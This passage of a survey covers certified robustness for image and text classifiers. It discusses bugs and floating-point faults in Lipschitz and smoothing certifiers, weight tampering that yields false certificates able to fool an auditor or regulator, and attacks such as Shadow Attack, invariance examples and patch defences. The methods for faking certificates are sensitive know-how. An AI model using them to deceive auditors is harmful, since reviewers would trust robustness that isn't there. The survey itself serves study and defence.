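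Errors in certification code can greatly overstate a network's robustness. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, without any robustness training, to an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network stayed as fragile as before, but the certification code now computed very small Lipschitz constants. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, nearly nine in ten. Someone could publish such a model online, and anyone who checked it with the same code would get the same certified accuracy.

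The second bug is in the score of the "abstain" class, which depends on the runner-up's score. To find the runner-up, the code should leave out only the top class, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the top score. When all the scores are equal, no runner-up remains, and the code certifies the answer at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

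The rounding fault appears when weights are near 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest size that the 32-bit format stores at full precision. For a toy network with two such weights, the code rounded the Lipschitz constant to zero and certified every input at every radius.

### Bounding the norm from above

Even with the first bug fixed, power iteration would be unsafe because it can underestimate the spectral norm of a weight matrix M. The routine repeatedly replaces a vector v with MᵀMv, then reports ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. The spectral norm is the maximum of this ratio, so the reported value is too low unless v lies in the direction that M stretches most. If the starting vector is perpendicular to that direction, the routine may never find it.

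Gram iteration, which Tobler and colleagues use instead, approaches the norm from the other side. It replaces the matrix M by MᵀM, which squares all the singular values, and repeats this n times to get M_n. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its spectral norm. Taking the square root n times undoes the squaring and gives

‖M‖ ≤ (‖M_n‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ)

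With each squaring, the largest singular value dominates the others more, so the bound tightens quickly. For the matrix M = [2 0; 0 1], whose true norm is 2, the two methods give:

| Rounds | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods are accurate after two rounds, but only the values in the right-hand column are safe to use in a certificate. Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices, so Leino and colleagues' faster estimate is still reasonable during training. The operator needs a guaranteed bound only once, when the weights are final.

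### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues built a certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each routine must guarantee and a proof tool checks that the code does so on every possible input. They proved that whenever the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, any input that produces those scores keeps its predicted class under every change of length up to ε. The proof assumes a few standard facts about vectors and matrices.

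The program computes with exact fractions. Where it approximates, as with square roots, it rounds in the direction that keeps the certificate valid. To stop the fractions growing during Gram iteration, it shortens the entries to 16 decimal places and increases the norm by a bound on the resulting error.

The stricter method certified almost as many images as Leino and colleagues' code. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for their code. The loss was 0.05 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. The bugs and the use of power iteration therefore had little effect on the results for networks that had not been tampered with.

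Exact arithmetic is slow, however. Bounding the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, although certifying each image afterwards took only about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each layer), and the CIFAR-10 network of this kind had a clean accuracy of 57.7%. Tobler and colleagues also point out that the proof covers a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds.

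### Adversarial examples at the edge of the ball

If a certified radius is too large by even one part in a trillion, the guarantee is false in a thin shell just inside that radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched this shell for adversarial examples. Their attack moves from the input towards the nearest decision boundary until it reaches the certified radius. It then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values, because ordinary attacks such as PGD take steps far too coarse to land in the shell. One MNIST image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, and a change of computed length 333.6087764918924 altered its predicted label.

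The attacker's measurement of the change is also rounded, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. The lenient count includes any change whose length, computed with ordinary software, is within the certified radius. The strict count includes a change only if a guaranteed upper bound on its length is within that radius. On random linear classifiers, whose certified radius should equal the exact distance to the boundary, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on the lenient count and 5% on the strict one. On linear classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the highest rates were 23% on the lenient count and 0.16% on the strict one.

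Jin and colleagues also attacked a network with 100 hidden units and used a solver to verify the radius at which each attack had succeeded. The solver wrongly reported 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) as safe. The count is lenient, so some of these cases may come from how the change was measured.

An error in the thirteenth decimal place gives an attacker no practical advantage. However, Jin and colleagues showed that no fixed safety margin subtracted from every radius is enough for all models. They constructed a linear classifier with inputs in the billions and weights of a few billionths, and its computed radius was off by as much as 1,000.

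Interval arithmetic is a sounder repair. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up after each operation, and reports the lower bound of the radius. When Jin and colleagues used it on the random linear classifiers, their attack never succeeded.

### Smoothing and the noise that gives the image away

Jin and colleagues also reported successful attacks on randomized smoothing, with success rates of up to 21% on MNIST. Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce this result in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* and suggested two reasons. First, Jin and colleagues seem to have classified the altered image by a simple majority of sampled votes. A narrow majority for the wrong class can occur by chance, so a fair test also needs a confidence bound on that vote. Second, the attack tried 1,000 altered versions of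 each image, which makes a chance success more likely.

The reported rates support this objection. When the number of votes rose from 100 to 10,000, the success rate fell from 8.8% to 0.4% with noise of σ = 3, and from 21.1% to 4.8% with σ = 7. More votes reduce sampling error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study how their success rate relates to the error probability that smoothing allows. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that rounding invalidates smoothing's guarantee.

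Voráček and Hein then showed another way that rounding can invalidate a smoothing certificate. The smoothing proof requires the noisy copies of two similar images to be hard to tell apart, but rounded sums can reveal which number the noise was added to. In their toy 8-bit format, adding noise to 6.5 can give 2 or 2.25 but never 2.125, although the format can store 2.125. A base classifier that receives 2.125 can therefore rule out 6.5 as the original value.

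One audit used a single-pixel classifier that subtracts 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is unchanged. When the pixel was 210/255, essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies were assigned class 1, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 at σ = 0.5. When the pixel was 0, only 46% were assigned class 1, so the predicted class changed at a distance of 0.82, inside the certified radius.

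The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could add such a classifier to a normal network to fool a regulator who uses a known test set, much as car makers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests.

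Their repair is to round each noisy pixel to a whole grey level before passing it to the classifier. Only finitely many levels are then possible, so a program can compute the probability of each one very precisely and draw the noisy pixel directly from random integers, without adding Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the sound and standard procedures gave certified accuracies within about a point of each other. The sound procedure took 9.87 seconds per image when it reused the same noise for all the images and 31.7 seconds when it drew new noise each time, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard procedure.

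The near-identical results suggest that ordinary smoothed classifiers don't exploit rounding, and Voráček and Hein found none that did. They still argue for the repair because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, and the repair adds almost no overhead. The repair is less convenient for inputs that don't come in fixed levels.

### Rounding inside the network

A certifier can make no arithmetic errors and still wrongly certify a network, because the network itself rounds its calculations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) demonstrated this for an exact verifier. Jia and Rinard dimmed photographs until the verifier barely certified them as safe, then made altered versions that rounding errors pushed across the decision boundary. They also found that five ways of computing the same convolution in PyTorch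 rounded differently, so each had to be attacked separately.

Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true distance to the decision boundary, and this margin might be large enough to cover floating-point rounding errors. Voráček and Hein expected the errors to be very small in such networks. Murray (2026), who had worked on the Dafny certifier, tested its guarantees in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. False certificates existed for all three image networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

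The result changed when Murray let the attacker choose the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer, and a second bias in the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the scores and does not change the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to a million gives exactly a million. The rounding errors are larger than the small differences that decide the class.

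The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them. With similar networks, Murray found adversarial examples for 204 certified Fashion-MNIST images (2.5% of those certified) and 370 certified CIFAR-10 images (7.9%).

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can move the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and adds an allowance for rounding:

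1. The margin that the computer reports for image x differs from the real-number margin by at most E₁.
2. Anywhere within distance ε of x, the real-number margin is lower by at most Lε, where L bounds the difference between the two scores directly.
3. The margin that the computer would report for the altered image differs from its real-number margin by at most E₂.

The certificate holds if the reported margin exceeds Lε + E₁ + E₂ for every rival class. To compute E₁ and E₂, Murray follows the error through the network. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly the layer's spectral norm, and adds new error proportional to the size of its input and the number of terms it sums. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

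The allowance assumes the worst case, so Murray also tightens it with measurements from a more precise 64-bit run of the same network. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified. EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements.

| Dataset | Radius | Rounding ignored | With allowance | With allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
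| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss in radius depends on the size of E₁ + E₂ relative to Lε. On EMNIST, this sum averaged 0.08 times Lε, equivalent to a radius of about 0.02. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 1.09 times Lε, so an image needed roughly the margin for a radius of 0.295 to get a certificate for 0.141. Rounding errors grow with the l2 norm of the input, while the margin needed grows with the radius. The two networks have the same hidden layers, but the l2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times the radius being certified, compared with 35 times for EMNIST.

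Murray proved the method's theorems in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The certifier rejected every known false certificate. It runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and bounds the rounding error, which reduced the time to bound the CIFAR-10 network's norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

### Low precision and the largest networks

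The largest Lipschitz-bounded networks use even coarser arithmetic. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with 16-bit numbers. Low precision in training does not by itself invalidate a certificate, because the certificate depends only on the finished weights and on how the operator stores them and runs the network.

LipNeXt's certificates assume that L is 1 because its matrices are orthogonal, but a computer can't store most orthogonal matrices exactly. Even a rotation by 45 degrees has entries of 1/√2, which can't be written in finitely many digits. If rounding raised each layer's norm to 1.0005, the product over a hundred layers would be 1.05, and the radii would be about 5% too large. The operator can easily correct this by bounding the norms of the stored matrices with Gram iteration and dividing the radii by the product of the bounds.

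Running the network in 16-bit arithmetic is a bigger problem. When Murray ran the three image networks this way, false certificates appeared at radii of 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32 bits, and Murray's method certified no inputs. Its bounds become useless when a layer sums 2,048 or more products in the standard 16-bit format, and many of the LipNeXt models in Hu and colleagues' scaling tests are at least that wide.

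These bounds may be too pessimistic for modern hardware, because many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. Murray leaves this case to future work. Until that work is done, the radii of a network that runs in 16 bits are guaranteed only for an idealised version of it. Running the finished network in 32 bits would make the errors far smaller, but it would use more memory and slow down predictions.

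### What an audit can establish

Most of these faults are ordinary engineering problems. The tie bug needs a small correction, Gram iteration replaces an estimate of the norm with a bound, and exact or interval arithmetic handles rounding in the certifier. Rounding in the network is harder to repair. Even with measurements, Murray's allowance removes more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates.

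A proof on paper does not guarantee that a program running on a particular machine issued correct certificates for a given set of weights. An audit can show that a certificate is wrong by finding one counterexample, but failing to find any does not prove that the certificates are correct. Formal verification covers every input, but only under the assumptions in its specification. Murray's counterexamples refute certificates from a program with a machine-checked proof, because the proof assumed that the network computes without rounding error.

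How much auditing a certificate needs therefore depends on who supplied the model. If an operator trained the network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is unlikely to matter at the usual radii. Someone who downloads a network should compute upper bounds on the norms and allow for rounding before trusting its advertised certified accuracy, or even a recalculation with the same code.

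## Attacks and errors that the norm ball leaves out

A norm ball is a poor approximation of the set of changes that leave a picture showing the same thing, a set nobody can define exactly. The ball excludes some of these changes. A tilted photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but it usually lies far outside the certified ball. A large ball can also include changes that alter what the picture shows. A few grey strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 within such a ball, and a certificate then guarantees the wrong answer. Some critics also doubt that real attackers have any reason to keep their changes inside the ball.

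### Harmless changes that lie far away

Suppose a 32 by 32 colour picture is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the edge by one pixel turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white. This changes 96 values by 1 each, so the change has an l2 norm of √96, or about 9.8, while most certified radii for pictures of this size are around 1 or less. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in any of the usual norms for most images.

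Modern networks tolerate many such changes, though no certificate covers them. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, on everyday photographs. Flipping, blurring, compressing or removing colour from the photographs lowered the smallest version's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but rotating them lowered it from 94.9% to 82.6%. When the task was to find other photographs of the same building, rotation lowered the score from 84.5 to 28.6.

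These were ordinary distortions that nobody had tuned to fool the network. PGD reduced the same network's classification accuracy to zero with changes of at most 3/255 per value. Small worst-case changes are therefore a serious weakness, which certificates address, but an attacker can also search for the worst large change.

### Wrong labels with valid certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, carried out such a search. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ that gives the picture x a wrong label w and a large certified radius, while still looking natural. It maximizes

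−loss(x + δ, w) − λ₁·C(δ) − λ₂·TV(δ) − λ₃·D(δ)

The first term pushes the picture deep into the region that the classifier labels w. The other terms replace the usual limit on the norm:

- C penalizes a large average change in any colour channel.
- TV penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, so the change looks like soft shading.
- D penalizes differences between the red, green and blue changes, so pixels get lighter or darker but keep their colour.

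Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, because a large certified radius requires nearly all of them to get the same wrong label. It takes 300 gradient steps for each wrong class and keeps the best result. It caused the smoothed classifier to mislabel every test image on which it had not abstained. A version restricted to lightening and darkening succeeded on 98.5%.

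| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images received wrong labels with larger certified radii than those of the natural images, so an operator who trusted large radii would have favoured the attacked ones. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where the attacked images had a larger mean radius only at σ = 0.25, and the difference was 0.01. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so trying all of them might produce larger radii.

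They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies l-infinity balls by tracking the range of values that each layer can produce. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its smaller networks gave 28% of natural images a correct, certified label on average, and gave 33% of the attacked images a wrong, certified label.

These certificates were all correct. Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the distance between the attacked picture and a correctly labelled original must be at least the sum of their certified radii. For the average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, this sum is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by about five grey levels, so a change can exceed the certified radius and still be easy to overlook. Ghiasi and colleagues print examples that look natural but report no test with human viewers.

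### Changes inside the ball that alter the true label

A classifier can also fail by keeping the same answer when the correct answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small changes to a picture that alter what people see in it but not the classifier's prediction. They call the altered pictures invariance adversarial examples, because the classifier is too invariant to the change.

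The researchers used handwritten digits from MNIST, the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the norm bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same bound. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels for a digit agreed on the same new class.

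| Change allowed | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 on average), by any amount | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then took a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at an l-infinity radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but it matched the people's labels on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it matched their labels on 12%, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was correct, but its definition of accuracy treated the original label as the right answer everywhere in the ball.

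Robust training made this failure more common. An ordinary network's labels matched people's labels on 51% of the program's successful digits at 0.4, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks. Training against larger changes lowered the match rate further.

Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, which lets crude features predict the class well. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, though the networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

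A radius of 0.4 is extreme. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have certified predictions for two different digits. The usual l-infinity radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is only 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, and a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain. Common test radii are not far below these values. At the l2 radius of 36/255 that papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks use, a change could hardly alter the true label unless the picture was already ambiguous.

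Choosing a better radius doesn't remove the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues argue as follows:

1. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the true label.
2. If the norm doesn't match human judgement, some harmless change is larger than ε*.
3. A classifier that is robust only up to ε* may still fail on that harmless change.
4. A classifier that is robust beyond ε* gives the wrong answer when the true label changes.

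In one ImageNet example, a change of l2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird plainly visible. A distance that always matched human judgement would provably be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

### Whether attackers stay inside the ball

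Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defences and asked which real attackers those defences would stop. Nearly all the papers assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. In 2018, the group could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes attackers who have much more freedom than a norm ball allows. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video or add a thick border to get past copyright filters, because viewers will tolerate the changes. A spammer can design an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. In a popular example from the field, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car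 misreads it, but knocking the sign over would be easier.

An attacker who can choose the image may not need to alter it, and can instead submit natural images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes the attack easier. The largest LipNeXt model misclassifies 43% of unaltered ImageNet test images, so an attacker needs 2.3 tries on average, compared with about nine against an ordinary classifier with 88.6% accuracy.

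Simple alterations also fooled the most robust MNIST network of the time, which researchers had failed to break within its l-infinity ball. An attacker with no knowledge of the network could fool it by drawing a random line across the digit, which took a median of six tries. When the attacker could repaint the background freely, the network's accuracy fell to zero, although a person could still read every digit.

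Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, added a dissent from part of this argument. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Small gradient-based changes, for example, work predictably and often carry over to other models. The recent attacks that used slightly altered pictures against commercial assistants support this view. An attacker has good reason to keep the change faint if other people will see the picture, but even then does not have to keep it small in any particular norm.

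### What a certificate tells the operator and the attacker

Cullen and colleagues object in their position paper that a certificate cannot show whether a picture has been attacked, and the Shadow Attack confirms this. They suggest that the only reliable signal may be a missing certificate, but that is also a poor sign of an attack. At a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt model labels at least 16% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly but cannot certify them. The objection matters less when the operator knows that the attacker's changes are smaller than the certified radius, because the label would then have been the same without the attack.

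They also argue that certificates can guide an attacker. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, had tested this with an attack in two stages:

1. While the picture keeps its original label, the attacker steps further than its certified radius, since any shorter step is sure to fail.
2. Once the label changes, the altered picture has a certified radius of its own. The attacker moves it back towards the original by slightly less than that radius, which cannot restore the right label, and repeats this to shrink the change.

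Against a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median change of 0.83, taking about half a second per image. PGD succeeded on 92% with a median change of 0.92 and took four times as long. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. The medians include only successes, so the new attack's median may be lower partly because it failed on harder images.

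The attack reduces the computation needed for the search but never succeeds inside a valid certified radius. The attacker in these tests could also compute gradients through the smoothed classifier and knew σ, which is enough to work out the certificates. Hiding the certificates would therefore not stop anyone who has the model, though it might hinder an outsider who sees only the system's answers. For that case, Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class, without the radius or the vote shares, but they left testing this to later work.

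In the position paper's last objection, Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will give people false confidence and lead them to neglect other security measures, as when companies use privacy guarantees as advertising. The worry is plausible, but they present no study of how users interpret certificates. It applies most to systems that display a radius beside each label, because the radius looks like a measure of how much to trust that label.

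### What partial protection is worth

Defenders of certificates can reply that the theorem's guarantee still holds as stated. Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificates in their experiment were technically correct, and Cullen and colleagues accept that incomplete protection can still improve security. Certified classifiers usually make more mistakes on clean pictures, so whether they improve security in practice depends on how often attackers use the kind of change that the certificate covers.

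Smoothing lowers the clean accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier from 88.6% to 82.8%, but certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5. Suppose a share q of the images come from attackers who stay within that radius, and the ordinary classifier always fails on those images. Its accuracy is then 88.6(1 − q), while the smoothed classifier's is at least 82.8(1 − q) + 71.1q. Smoothing gives higher accuracy once q exceeds about 7.5%. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar comparison for a defence without certificates, which is worth using when attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

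If attackers use rotations or stickers instead of norm-bounded changes, the certificate gives no guarantee, and the model is still less accurate on clean inputs. An operator who expects such attacks needs a proof that covers them.

### A certificate against patches

Patch attacks are the best-developed alternative to the norm ball. The attacker can put anything inside a small square anywhere in the picture, like a printed sticker attached to an object. A 32 by 32 pixel patch covers about 2% of an ImageNet picture but can change it by an l2 distance of up to 55, so an ordinary l2 certificate is useless against patches.

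Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover parts of the picture with masks until one of them hides the patch. The operator has to assume a maximum patch size. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture, masks 64 pixels wide at six positions along each side are enough, because every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of these 36 masks. The procedure is:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
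2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and add every possible second mask. If all the resulting answers agree, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from step 1.

The picture has a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. The proof shows that no step can then return a wrong answer:

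- In step 1, some mask hides the patch and gives the right answer, so the answers cannot all agree on a wrong one.
- In step 2, whatever the first mask is, some second mask hides the patch. At least one answer is therefore right, and again they cannot all agree on a wrong one.
- If the most common answer is wrong, the mask that hides the patch disagrees with it. Every second mask then leaves the answer right, so step 2 returns it and the procedure never reaches step 3.

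On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against patches covering up to 2% of the pixels. Earlier certified defences against patches had reached a clean accuracy of only about 55%. PatchCleanser works with any image classifier, and *CertMask* (2025) still compares its own method with it as the state of the art.

However, the classifier must recognize partly hidden objects. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two networks that classify traffic signs. With normal training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of test images. Training on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. The experiment tested only digital patches, not printed stickers.

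Certification also requires the clean picture and its true label, which an operator doesn't have for a new image. Xiang and colleagues therefore offer certified accuracy as an estimate of how the system will perform, not as a guarantee for individual pictures. *MRCert* (2026) tries to provide such guarantees for pictures that may already contain an adversarial patch. It certified some of these pictures, while PatchCleanser certified none. This partly answers Cullen and colleagues' objection, but only for patches of an assumed size.

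### Sparse changes, rotations and files

Voting can certify other sets of changes if the randomness matches what the attacker can do. If the attacker can alter a few pixels by any amount, the system can hide most of the picture at random for each vote. Suppose each vote uses 45 random pixels of a 784-pixel digit and the attacker changes eight. About 62% of the samples contain none of the altered pixels, so the attack can change any class's vote share by at most 38 percentage points. A class with more than 88% of the votes therefore keeps its majority.

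For rotations, the system can take a vote over copies of the image rotated by random angles. If the angles follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 30 degrees and 90% of the votes agree, the usual formula gives a certified rotation of 30 × 1.28, or about 38 degrees. Rotating a grid of pixels blurs it and cuts off the corners, so two rotations don't exactly equal one rotation by the combined angle. A rigorous certificate has to allow for this difference.

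Malicious programs are harder to cover. Deleting random bytes before each vote can certify a file against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that malware authors already encrypt their programs and randomize the code that decrypts them. This can change almost every byte while the program still does the same damage, so a limit on the number of edits covers only attackers who change little of the file.

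*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to the 14 to 27 features that a network intruder sets directly. An intruder can set the size of outgoing packets, for example, but not the server's replies. On two datasets, the method certified 55% to 100% of test samples against changes of up to 5% of each such feature's range. On a third, certified accuracy was 24% or less with the standard training recipe and about 70% after training on more noisy copies.

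Most of the benefit came from training with the same noise that the certificate used. Li's choice of features added 4 to 19 points on one dataset, compared with ordinary smoothing that was also trained with matching noise. The 5% limit is also still a norm ball. If port numbers are scaled over their full range, the limit lets an intruder change a connection's port number by about 3,300, but a real intruder may be able to pick any of the 65,536 ports.

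### Where a norm ball is a fair model

A norm ball best fits errors whose maximum size is known but whose pattern is not. Camera noise is the usual example, although its l2 length grows with the number of pixels. Noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has a length of about 0.22 on a CIFAR-10 picture, which many certificates cover, but about 7 on the 1,024 by 1,024 street scenes that Massena and colleagues certify. Purely random noise also rarely points in the worst direction, so an operator can learn more about its effect by adding noise to test pictures than by requiring a certificate for every change of that length.

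Certificates are more useful for errors that may combine in a harmful direction. A miscalibrated sensor can add the same offset to every reading, and tests with independent random noise would miss its effect. Rounding to whole grey levels moves each value by at most half a level, so the rounded image stays within an l-infinity ball of that radius. Norm balls also suit instruments with a stated tolerance, especially when there are few of them. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified take five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so converting an l2 certificate into an l-infinity one divides the radius by only 2.2, compared with 388 for an ImageNet picture.

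## Certificates for text and for language models

Certificates for text need a different kind of noise and a different measure of distance. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Adding Gaussian noise to token number 1,042 might give 1,042.3, which isn't a token, and token number 1,043 may be an unrelated word. A system can instead add the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token. But Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that the resulting certificates usually don't cover even one inserted or deleted word.

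### Counting edits

The usual distance for text is edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Adding a letter to the front of "the cat sat" shifts all the original letters by one place, so a position-by-position comparison would find changes almost everywhere, but the edit distance is 1. Some researchers count edits in characters and others in words or tokens, so their radii aren't directly comparable.

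Edit distance has the same weakness as a norm. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" is a single-word edit that reverses the meaning.

Unlike with images, only finitely many texts lie within a given edit distance, which helps the defender. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports that the largest set of texts within one character edit of a short news item had 85,686 members. Running a small classifier on all of them gave an exact answer and took up to 29 seconds per item on average. Two edits allow billions of texts, which are too many to check in practice.

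### A Lipschitz bound for character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own method, LipsLev, replaces this search with a Lipschitz bound. Edit distance applies only to the text, while the layers of a network pass on sequences of vectors, so LipsLev defines the distance between two such sequences as the smallest total size of the edits that turn one into the other. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the norm of their difference. For sequences of characters, a suitable choice of norm gives every edit a size of 1, so the distance equals ordinary edit distance.

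LipsLev then bounds how much each layer can enlarge this distance and divides the layer's output by that bound. After this, one character edit can change the gap between two classes' scores by at most 1. The certified radius is the gap rounded down, so a gap of 2.6 certifies two edits.

The table shows the best of three versions of the method for each dataset, judged by certified accuracy at one edit. All figures are percentages.

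| Dataset | Clean | Safe at one edit (exhaustive check) | Certified at one edit | Correct under attack at two edits | Certified at two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics of news items) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

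The exhaustive check is exact, so the gap between the third and fourth columns is due entirely to slack in the Lipschitz bound. The gap is 23 points on AG-News and less than one point on Fake-News. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

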